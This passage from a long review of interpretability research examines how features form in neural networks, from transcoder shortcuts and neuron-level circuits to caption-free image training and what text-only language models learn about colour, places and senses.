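The cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce both layers perfectly without activating any latents in the second. Four of its first-layer latents each recognised a different one of the four input combinations whose answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly. A graph of this transcoder would lead straight from the inputs to the answer, although the real network can't produce the answer without its second layer. Separate transcoders for each layer kept the intermediate step.

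The training objective encourages this shortcut because it penalises each latent according to the combined length of everything it writes. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to one layer has a combined length of 1. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a second layer, the combined length rises to √2, or about 1.41, whereas using a separate latent for the second layer would bring the total to 2. A shortcut that gives the right output is therefore likely to incur a smaller penalty than the real sequence of steps.

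Real language models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

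The bias tends to remove intermediate steps, so it is unlikely to have created the Texas step in the Dallas example, and the swap test also supports that step. But the bias could have produced or exaggerated the direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Because the bias removes steps, a graph with few steps is poor evidence that a model built a feature in few steps.

### Tracing the model's own units

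Researchers can trace a computation through the MLPs' own units instead of using a learned substitute for the MLPs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B this way. It scores each set of units for faithfulness by setting all the other units to their average activations and measuring how strongly the model still prefers the correct verb. If the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 with every unit set to its average and 4.6 with only the chosen units intact, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. About 200 MLP units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.

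Earlier studies had needed far more units because they looked at the MLP's output, after it has mixed its units together. Arora and colleagues looked at the activations before that mixing and used a better method to estimate each unit's effect. They then repeated the task with cities, states and capitals in an instruction-tuned version of Llama. Small sets of units handled steps such as getting from a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. These results are valuable evidence for the intermediate step because they come from a different model and don't rely on a transcoder.

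*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) explains part of this agreement. Across 13 published transcoders, many latents were near copies of single MLP units, with input and output directions that closely matched the same unit's. These copies were uncommon in early layers. In late layers they were a minority of latents but accounted for 58% of all latent activity in the smallest Gemma model tested and 83% in the largest.

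The remaining latents look much less secure. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders with different random seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In most configurations, copies of units made up the majority of the latents that reappeared across seeds. The researchers also tested how closely a transcoder reproduces the effect of small input changes on the MLP's output. The transcoder scored about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The copies alone scored about the same, while all the other latents together scored only 0.05.

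In transcoders that keep a fixed number of latents active, the copies had turned almost perpendicular to their random starting directions, but the other latents typically still had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to theirs. To that extent, these latents' directions come from the random numbers in the researchers' training run, and tracing them back through the layers would reveal little about the model.

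This doesn't overturn the Dallas result. Anthropic's transcoder was of the JumpReLU type, and in the one JumpReLU transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski checked for this effect, most active latents had moved far from where they started. Their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is only preliminary. They also found that transcoder latents identified particular two-word phrases about three quarters of the time, while single units almost never did. On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three polysemantic units, but a few latents that mixed two to four units responded only to red. So the units are a better starting point than many researchers had assumed, but some features are probably spread across several of them.

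### Computation without nameable features

All this work assumes that the steps between input and output are features that someone could name. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions this. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have something similar. The counter would matter to the calculation but correspond to nothing in the text, so a search for the inputs that activate it would find no pattern. To understand it, someone would have to understand the procedure it belongs to.

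The essay goes further, using a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might contain an explicit statement of how knights move, but something has to apply that statement, and eventually the explanation must end in machinery that behaves correctly without consulting another statement. A network could likewise conform to the rule through many small dispositions, with no direction that represents it. On this view, circuits may come first, and a feature is sometimes just their by-product.

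The cases in this section answer part of the objection. The swap from Texas to California shows that some calculations pass through features people can name, and the constructed account doesn't require that all of them do. But these examples come from cases where the researchers' methods worked. Lindsey and colleagues found no satisfying explanation for three quarters of the prompts they tried, so we can't assume that the rest of the model works like the examples.

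The objection also implies that training could have built a complex feature even if researchers can't find the simpler features behind it. Training could have built it from steps that have no names, as Rule and Piantadosi suggest for the concept DACHSHUND. Tests on the untrained network and the checkpoints can still show that the feature formed during training, even if nobody can say what it formed from.

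## Training image networks with and without words

Features that form during training may or may not depend on words. Researchers can test this directly in image networks by training one network on pictures with captions and another on the same pictures alone. CLIP and DINO, the best-known networks of the two kinds, seem to have different features, but they also learned from different pictures, so the captions may not explain the difference.

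### Matching captions and matching crops

CLIP consists of an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. OpenAI's researchers trained both on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them, as they report in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The task is to work out which caption belongs to which picture. A batch of N pictures and N captions has N² possible pairings, of which N are right and N² − N are wrong, as *Fine-Grained Classification* (2025) explains. Training raises the cosine similarity of the right pairs and lowers that of the wrong ones by minimising

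L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( e^(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_ij/τ) ) + log( e^(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_ji/τ) ) ]

s_ij is the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. The first fraction is the share of picture i's total score that goes to its own caption, and the second is the share of caption i's total score that goes to its own picture.

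Suppose a batch contains captioned pictures of a spider and a bicycle, and τ is 0.1. If the spider picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 to the bicycle's, its own caption gets e³/(e³ + e²), or 73% of the score, and the loss for that picture is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If training raises the first similarity to 0.5, the share rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05. A photograph of a spider and a cartoon of one both have to match captions that mention spiders, so training pulls their vectors together however different they look, even though the formula never compares two pictures with each other.

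DINO, which *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced, uses neither captions nor labels. It trains one network, the student, to predict the output of another, the teacher, for a different view of the same picture. In the usual set-up, a program cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each picture. The teacher sees only the large crops, while the student sees all ten. Each network ends in K numbers, which a softmax step turns into positive shares that add up to 1. If p_t holds the teacher's shares for one crop and p_s the student's shares for another, the loss, as *DinoTwins* (2025) writes it, is

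L = −Σ_k p_t(k) log p_s(k)

With K = 2, a teacher output of (0.9, 0.1) and a student output of (0.6, 0.4) give a loss of 0.55. If the student output changes to (0.9, 0.1), the loss falls to 0.33.

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. The two networks could bring the loss to zero by giving the output (1, 0) for every picture. To prevent this, DINO adjusts the teacher's outputs by their running average. A later version, DINOv2, adds a second task in which the student receives a picture with some patches hidden and predicts the teacher's features for those patches.

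A small crop may show only a wheel while the teacher receives most of the car, so the student does better if it represents wheels and cars as related. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) argues that the two large crops are enough for meaningful features to form. Either way, the training signal comes from comparing parts of a single picture. A photograph of a car crash and a cartoon of one are never crops of the same picture, so DINO's training does not directly reward grouping them.

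DINO can still learn a good deal about objects. Researchers can use its attention step to mark which parts of a picture belong to the main object, then compare the marked area with an outline that a person drew. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports a score of 45.9% for DINO and 27.3% for a network of the same type trained on labels. A network therefore doesn't need words to learn a feature that separates an object from its background.

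### Features that seemed to need captions

The multimodal units that Goh and colleagues found in CLIP were the first strong sign that captions might create features. Neuroscientists had found a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Goh and colleagues compared this neuron with CLIP's "Spider-Man" unit and with a unit in InceptionV1 that detects people. The InceptionV1 unit responded to photographed faces but hardly to drawn ones.

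This comparison suggests that captions helped CLIP connect photographs, drawings and writing, but neither network was trained without words, because InceptionV1 learned from labels, which are also words. CLIP also saw a much wider range of pictures from the internet, so it had more opportunity to learn about drawings.

CLIP's response to writing is easier to connect with its captions. OpenAI found that handwritten text in a photograph can often make the network misclassify the image. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) attributes this sensitivity to text to captions that repeat words visible in the picture. If a shop sign and its caption both say "bakery", a network that can read the sign will match the pair more easily. DINO's training doesn't reward reading in this way, because DINO can match two crops of the sign by their colours and lettering without connecting the letters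 to a bakery.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Stevens, Chao and colleagues compared individual features in CLIP and DINOv2. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on the networks' activations for ImageNet pictures, then looked at the patches that most activated each latent. One CLIP latent was active on car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 latent they found was active on only some of these examples. They found DINOv2 latents for particular visual details, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but none that covered accidents in different styles.

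Stevens and colleagues found a similar difference for countries. A CLIP latent for Brazil was active on the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. A DINOv2 latent was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps. They conclude that language supervision leads networks to form abstract concepts that they don't form when trained on pictures alone.

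The missing latents are weak evidence that DINOv2 lacks the corresponding features. Two SAEs trained on the same network can share fewer than half of their latents, so another SAE trained on DINOv2 might have contained an accident latent. DINOv2 could also have a direction that represents accidents, even if the SAE split it into several latents. The comparison also favoured CLIP, because the researchers started with interesting CLIP latents and looked for DINOv2 equivalents. Starting from DINOv2 might have turned up features that CLIP seemed to lack.

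The label "accident" may also overstate what the CLIP latent detects, because the latent was active on damaged metal in general. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) raises this problem for CLIP latents generally. A latent labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of its fur. Their test cuts two overlapping crops from a picture, one shifted by a single patch, so that the shared patches have the same pixels but different surroundings. If a latent is active in the same places in both crops, it depends mostly on local detail. If its activity shifts, it depends more on the rest of the picture. The test could help show whether the "accident" latent responds to crashes or to bent metal, although the cartoons are already some evidence against bent metal.

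Stevens and colleagues also provide evidence of a feature that formed without words. They suppressed a latent for sand in DINOv2, which had learned without labels, and passed the altered activations to a classifier that assigns human-supplied labels to each patch of a picture. The classifier relabeled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" or "water", and its labels for the other patches hardly changed.

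A more basic problem is that CLIP and DINOv2 learned from different pictures. Most of DINOv2's 142 million training pictures came from ImageNet or were retrieved because they resembled ImageNet pictures. Counting repeats, the original DINO was trained on 384 million pictures and the original CLIP on 12.8 billion. Brazilian flags and cartoon crashes were probably more common in CLIP's training data, so captions may not explain why CLIP has features for them.

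### The same pictures without the captions

To remove this difference, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million pictures from the web. Both image networks were transformers of the same size, trained for 20 passes over the pictures with the same optimiser and learning rate. Only CLIP received the captions. The researchers then trained linear probes to classify pictures from each network's activations. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, with the original networks for comparison.

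| Test | Original CLIP | Original DINO | Matched CLIP (captions) | Matched DINO (no captions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Ten broad classes (CIFAR-10) | 93.4 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Car models | 80.8 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Flower species | 89.7 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| Bird species | 74.9 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 43.0 |

The results for ImageNet and the ten broad classes count against the strong form of the language account, at least for ordinary kinds of objects. The probes were trained with labels, but the matched DINO was trained without them, and the probes separated the classes about as well using its activations as they did using CLIP's.

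Car models are the best evidence that captions matter. The matched CLIP led by 20.6 percentage points, about the same as the gap between the original networks, so the pictures alone can't explain it. CLIP probably led because captions often name the model. Two crops of a red car usually share its colour and general shape, so DINO can match them without identifying the model. CLIP may also have read the cars' badges, but the experiment doesn't test this.

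Liu and colleagues conclude that language helps with fine distinctions in general, but in their own results the network trained without captions was 2 points better at telling flower species apart. This may be because flowers differ more in colour and texture, which DINO learns well, or because web captions seldom name the species.

For recognizing birds, a suitable set of pictures seems to have helped more than captions did. Captions raised accuracy from 43.0% to 52.3% in the matched networks, while the original DINO, which learned from ImageNet without its labels, reached 71.0%. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, so it probably contains many more birds than a random sample of web images would. The original DINO also trained for longer, so the comparison is rough.

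Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of pictures that one network represented as similar (a cosine similarity above 0.8) and the other did not (below 0.5). The pairs that only CLIP treated as similar tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same writing, while those that only DINO treated as similar tended to share colours or a visual style. This fits the earlier comparison by Stevens and colleagues, but here different training pictures can't explain the difference between the networks.

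Liu and colleagues' numerical evidence for this contrast is less convincing. For pictures of different letters and digits, the average cosine similarity was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, which suggests that CLIP separated the symbols better. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP, and they take this small difference as evidence that DINO separates patterns better. But two networks can spread their vectors out differently, so their cosine similarities may not be directly comparable.

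For a broader test, the researchers connected each image network to a language model and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. On questions that required reading text in the picture, the version with CLIP scored 47.5% and the version with DINO scored 40.0%. Their scores were within half a point on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts. We would expect this pattern if captions mainly taught CLIP to read.

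The gaps depended on the language model, however. When Liu and colleagues replaced Vicuna-7B with Qwen2-7B, CLIP's lead in reading shrank to 3.8 points (51.4% against 47.6%). A new gap of 3.9 points appeared on general questions, where CLIP scored 57.9% and DINO 54.0%. Scores on such questions therefore reflect both the network's features and how well a particular language model can use them.

They also replaced CLIP's text encoder, which had started from random weights, with a pretrained language model. The average score across all the question sets fell slightly, from 41.4% to 40.5%, though it should have risen if CLIP's features depended on a rich understanding of language. Perhaps captions help by indicating which pictures belong together, and a simple text encoder is enough for that.

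Neither network had much training by current standards. DINO normally goes through ImageNet 300 times, so 20 passes through a larger and more varied collection may have left it further from its best performance than CLIP was from its own. If so, more training should narrow the gap.

### Two billion pictures

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2 billion web pictures in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained networks with 1 to 7 billion weights, some on the pictures alone with DINOv2's method and others on the pictures and their captions with CLIP's method. They then connected each network to the language model Llama 3 8B and scored it on 16 sets of questions, four of which involve reading text and charts. The table shows the scores in per cent. The reading columns are averages of the paper's results for those four sets.

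| Weights in the network | All questions, no captions | All questions, captions | Reading, no captions | Reading, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 36.5 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 26.8 | 36.1 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 35.3 |

The networks trained without captions have the higher average from 5 billion weights upwards. At 5 billion, their lead is only 0.3 points and is partly due to a drop in CLIP's score. The CLIP network with 3 billion weights did better than the caption-free network with 5 billion. The trend is clearer, as the caption-free networks improved with each increase in size while CLIP hardly changed.

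The two networks did better on different tasks. At 7 billion weights, CLIP was about 4 points ahead in reading, but the caption-free network made up for this in the average by scoring 61.5% to CLIP's 55.4% on questions about what is visible and where. When Fan and colleagues trained the caption-free network on 8 billion pictures instead of 2 billion, counting repeats, its reading score rose to 39.4%. They report that this closed the gap with a CLIP network of the same size.

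Training on a higher share of pictures containing text also improved reading scores. Fan and colleagues used another model to select the 1.3% of their collection that showed charts, tables or documents. They then trained a network with 2 billion weights on those pictures alone, without captions, showing it each one about 77 times. It scored 40.4% on reading, compared with 26.8% for the same kind of network trained on the full collection and 36.1% for CLIP.

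The gain was largest on questions about charts. On one of the four reading tests, OCRBench, CLIP still led by 32.9% to 29.4%. The caption-free network also trained on pictures selected for the task, while CLIP trained on the full collection. A CLIP network trained on the selected pictures and their captions might have done better still. The experiment therefore shows that captions aren't necessary for a good reading score, though they may still help.

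The scores also depend on the type of caption-free training. Fan and colleagues trained other networks, called masked autoencoders, to reconstruct hidden parts of a picture. At 5 billion weights, this type of network scored 32.7% on reading questions, against 30.2% for the DINOv2 method, but did worse on most other questions. A weakness of one caption-free network may therefore come from its training method rather than the lack of words.

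Whether these networks learned without language depends on what we count as language. They had no captions, but many of their pictures contained signs, labels and pages of text. These show which letters tend to occur together, and sometimes what a word refers to, as when a jar of honey has "honey" printed on it. From two crops of that picture, a network could learn to associate the word with the honey. The experiment removed captions but kept the writing in the pictures, so it tests only one of the ways an image network can learn from language.

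A stricter test would train a network on pictures with no writing. Fan and colleagues come closest by training networks only on ImageNet, whose pictures mostly focus on objects. These networks scored about 46% on average regardless of size, and they read text poorly. But ImageNet is also far smaller and less varied than the web collection, so we can't attribute the lower scores to the lack of writing.

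The language model adds words at a later stage. After training an image network, Fan and colleagues froze its weights and trained a small adapter between it and the language model Llama. They then trained the adapter and Llama together on questions and answers about pictures. This later training can create links that the image network lacked. Suppose the image network gives the vector (1, 0) for a photograph of a spider and (0, 1) for the written word "spider". These vectors are unrelated, but an adapter unit with weights of (1, 1) responds equally to both. The complete system could then answer questions about spiders from either the photograph or the word, even though the image network has no unit like CLIP's "Spider-Man" unit.

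A good score therefore shows that the image network preserves the information the language model needs, in a form the language model can learn to use. It doesn't show that the image network has a single feature for the animal and its name. Linear probes don't use the language model, though they still learn from labels. On ImageNet, they reached 86.5% accuracy with the largest caption-free network, about the same as with a large CLIP network trained on more pictures. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' result for common objects.

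These studies compare the abilities of whole networks, so they don't show whether captions created the accident and Brazil features. Training several SAEs on each of Liu and colleagues' matched networks would be a fairer test. If accident latents kept appearing in the network trained with captions and never in the other, the evidence that captions create such features would be much stronger.

### Objects that nobody named

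One study does look at individual units, in a network that learned from a child's surroundings. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network called CVCL on about 200 hours of video recorded from one child's point of view between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired 600,285 frames with 37,500 transcribed remarks addressed to the child, and used a training method similar to CLIP's.

The child must have seen many things that nobody named on the recordings. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, looked for units in CVCL that respond to such objects. They labelled the units with a method called CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP as a source of names. CLIP scores every picture i against every candidate word j:

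P_ij = I_i · T_j

Here I_i is CLIP's vector for the picture and T_j is its vector for the word. The method compares a unit's activations on the same pictures with the scores for each word, and labels the unit with the word whose scores match best. This invented example has three pictures and two words.

| Picture | Unit's activation | CLIP's score for "rug" | CLIP's score for "clock" |
|---|---|---|---|
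| Rug | 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Clock | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Doorknob | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The unit's activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with "rug" and 0.52 with "clock", so the unit gets the label "rug". Ke and colleagues used 30,427 candidate words. Their pictures included 3,406 photographs of objects from 200 classes, each on a white background.

To test a label, they took the unit that best matched an object's name and showed the network four pictures, one of which contained the object. The network was correct if the picture with the object activated the unit most, so guessing would score 25%. They ran the same test on a network of the same design trained on the child's video with DINO's method, without speech. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "named" means the word occurs in the speech used to train CVCL.

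| Network | Named objects | Unnamed objects |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL (child's video and speech) | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| DINO (child's video only) | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| CLIP | 91.6 | 88.7 |
| Network trained on ImageNet labels | 88.2 | 93.3 |

CVCL did nearly as well on objects nobody had named as on named ones. The DINO network, trained without speech, did about as well as CVCL on both. If words were necessary for these features, we would expect CVCL to do much worse on unnamed objects and DINO to do badly on both kinds. The results better fit the account that features are constructed by processing, with words making at most a small difference to performance on the objects they name.

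Doorknobs were among the unnamed objects. Fodor thought it puzzling that people get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs. A network that never received the word seems to have acquired a doorknob unit from ordinary video, but to tell whether the video produced the unit, we would also need to know whether the network had one before training.

CVCL was much worse at connecting objects with their names. When it had to choose the picture whose vector best matched a word's vector, it was right only 36.2% of the time on named objects, compared with 79.5% when Ke and colleagues used single units. This gap would make sense if the network had formed features from the pictures and only loosely attached words to them. However, CLIP helped choose the single units, which gave that method an advantage.

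When Ke and colleagues gave CVCL's convolutional layers random weights and repeated the labelling, about 28% of the 200 class names (about 56) still matched a unit. They report a figure of slightly less than 50% for the trained CVCL, but list only 80 classes (31 named and 49 unnamed), or 40%. Random weights could therefore account for more than half of CVCL's coverage. Some of the untrained network's matches may reflect real selectivity for simple shapes, like the face units in the untrained AlexNet, while others are probably accidental.

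Accidental matches are likely because CLIP-Dissect gives every unit the best available word, however poor the match. Ke and colleagues show examples of units in CVCL whose labels clearly don't fit. The four-way test is meant to catch such mistakes, but it covers only objects for which the method found a unit, so the 76.8% is not CVCL's accuracy on all the objects that the child saw but nobody named.

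The test may also have reused pictures from the labelling step, because both drew on the same collection. Ke and colleagues ran five trials for each object. A unit that responded at random would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all five right, so among a few thousand such units, a few would get a perfect score by luck. If researchers chose units by their responses to the same pictures, they would tend to pick the lucky ones. The effect should be smaller here because the labelling step also uses many other pictures, but separate sets of pictures would rule it out.

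The "unnamed" category is also imprecise. It includes the ceiling fan, although "fan" is on the list of named objects. If someone said "fan" while the child was looking at the ceiling fan, CVCL received a word for it. The recordings cover only part of the child's life, but this matters less because CVCL could learn only from words in the recordings.

Most of these problems affect the networks with and without speech alike, so they matter less when comparing the two. But the two networks did not necessarily have labelled units for the same objects, so their scores may cover different classes. The comparison also assumes that speech could change CVCL's visual features. If its image layers had already learned from the video before the speech was added, and changed little afterwards, the two networks would score about the same even if words can affect visual features. A better test would start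 both networks from the same random weights, train one with speech and one without, and score them on the same unnamed objects using new pictures.

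## What training on text alone can supply

Every feature a language model learns in training is "acquired through language" in a broad sense, so the phrase needs a narrower meaning to be useful.

Some features concern words themselves, such as Pythia-1B's latent for the fragment "-ans". Others concern the world that the texts describe, such as where a city is or which colours look alike. Others are specific to one language, such as a latent in BLOOM-1B that responds to main verbs only in English. A feature can be of more than one kind. For example, a latent for plural nouns that name people depends on both a word's grammar and what it refers to.

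Language models unsurprisingly learn features of words, because spelling and grammar are directly present in their training text, just as edges are in the images used to train an image network. Features of the world are harder to explain, since a model trained only on text receives no sensory input about colours or places.

### Colour

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether three language models, including BERT, represent colours in a way that matches how people see them. They used 330 colour chips that 51 people had each named. They placed each chip in a space where distance reflects how different two colours look, with coordinates for lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. To get a vector for each of the 18 most common colour words, they put the word into 366 simple sentences, such as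 "the skirt is red", and averaged each model's activations.

They then compared how the model and human vision rank pairs of colours by similarity, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

Suppose people see red and orange as the most alike, then red and blue, then orange and blue. In a model's vectors, red and orange are also the most alike, but the other two pairs are in the opposite order. The two rankings agree on two of the three comparisons between pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

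The best layer of BERT scored 0.24, meaning about 62% of comparisons agreed, compared with 50% by chance. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, and it was weaker in smaller versions of BERT. But fastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words found near it, did almost as well, scoring 0.23. A model can therefore learn something from text about how colours look, even with a method much simpler than BERT.

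In a second test, linear probes predicted a chip's coordinates from the average vector of the words people had used for it. Selectivity was 0.76 for BERT, 0.78 for another model, ELECTRA, and 0.70–0.72 for plain counts of neighbouring words. The people who named the chips may have supplied most of the information behind these scores. Suppose "blue" and "green" had unrelated random vectors **b** and **g**. If 30 people call a chip blue and 21 call it green, its vector is (30**b** + 21**g**)/51. A linear probe can learn to turn **b** into the coordinates of a typical blue and **g** into those of a typical green, and it will then place the chip correctly between them. Abdou and colleagues' control, which shuffled the chips' coordinates, would not detect this. The similarity rankings are better evidence because they use no trained probe.

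Text can carry this information because people use colour words to describe things. Colour words that modified a wider range of words matched human vision better than those that mostly occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death". Abdou and colleagues note that people born blind also learn a good deal about which colours are similar, so direct experience of colour isn't the only way to acquire this knowledge.

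### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map and a timeline in the Llama-2 models. They gave a model a name, such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra", and recorded its activations at the last token. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, by minimising

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A holds the activations for one name, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and W holds the probe's weights. The second term discourages large weights. The table shows the explained variance (R²) on names the probes were not trained on.

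| What the probe predicts | Number of names | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location, United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location, New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

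More complex probes were barely more accurate, and accuracy rose through the first half of the layers. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models learn more than a collection of superficial statistics and have some of the basic ingredients of a world model.

They also raised the serious objection that a model might represent only which country a place is in, with an unrelated direction for each country. A latitude probe could then learn to output 65 for the Norway direction and 0 for the Kenya direction. It would give every Norwegian town the same latitude and still get a high R², because most of the variation in latitude is between countries. The map would be in the probe, which learned it from the coordinates the researchers supplied.

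To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the error as the proportion of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. They called this weak evidence for a map, since the model could also have features for regions larger than a country.

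A probe can also get some of its information from how a name is spelled. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates from short sequences of letters in the names, without a language model. This gave an R² of 0.61 for places worldwide and 0.46 for places in the United States. Some names even contain their location, because Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote entries such as "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg treats the spelling score as a floor and asks how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the model's activations cover:

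U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

For places worldwide, the largest Llama-2 model scores (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 0.77, so most of what spelling leaves unexplained can be read from the model. For New York City, the spelling floor is 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The published scores of 0.22 and 0.36 are not above that interval, so neither is evidence of a map of the city.

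The baseline matters for the triggered account too, because a probe could probably learn some geography from the spelling of place names even in an untrained Llama. Only accuracy above that baseline is good evidence that training contributed.

### Word associations or a map?

Places in the same region tend to appear in text alongside the same languages, foods and institutions. A probe could use these associations to estimate a place's location even if the model had no map. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested this by giving the same kind of probe fixed word vectors instead of a model's activations. For each name, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of its words. He also tried vectors learned separately for each Wikipedia article, which distinguish places that share a name. The table compares them on the places that had an article vector. The last column shows how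 well the predictions rank places from south to north within a country, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Input to the probe | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Order within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 |

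The article vectors did about as well as Llama-2 on year of death (0.80 versus 0.82). Barenholtz also looked for ordinary words whose vectors were closer to the names of places further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and western ones to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can combine many of these words into a rough estimate of longitude, even though no single word indicates a longitude.

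The article vectors had an advantage because the researcher had identified which place each name meant, while Llama-2 had to infer this. The vectors also came from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. The comparison with Llama-2 is therefore not fair, but the vectors' results show that fixed associations can support a high R².

Most of the score reflects knowing the country. A predictor that placed every name at the average position of its true country reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's scores. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, a harder test than leaving out one country, every method did worse than always guessing the average position. This result suggests that the probes' maps don't extend far beyond the regions they were trained on.

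Llama-2's activations also contain geographical information finer than a place's country. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest. Its predictions still had a correlation of about 0.54 with places' true latitude and longitude within their countries. When he also removed what the activations shared with fixed word vectors, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, so these word vectors don't account for all of the finer information.

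Neither method shows whether the model uses what a probe can read. Gurnee and Tegmark have some evidence that it does. They found single units in Llama-2 whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes. When they fixed one such unit at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared.

The dispute about maps is over whether training turned associations into something more like a map, which is mostly separate from the question of origin. Fixed word vectors are also learned from text, so even if associations explain the whole result, the feature still came from language. For the locations of places, the evidence supports the view that models represent countries well and positions within them less well.

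### Smell, touch and movement

People rarely write down what everyone already knows from having a body, so a model trained only on text should know less about how things smell or feel than about whether they are pleasant. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this with about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate each word on scales that people had already used, with nearly the same instructions. For example, they asked how strongly one experiences a flower by smelling it. The human ratings came from two collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants.

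*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) explains that six of the scales covered senses, including sight, smell and awareness of the body's internal state. Five covered actions with the legs, arms, mouth, head or torso. Seven others, including pleasantness, excitement, size and how easy a word is to picture, did not ask about a particular sense or movement.

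People don't agree perfectly with each other, so Xu and colleagues compared the correlations between a model and individual people with the correlations between pairs of people. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Scales | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
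| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movements | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Of the four models, only GPT-4 had any successes on the sensory and movement scales. Finding no difference between a model and people doesn't prove that they match, but the decline across the three groups is large.

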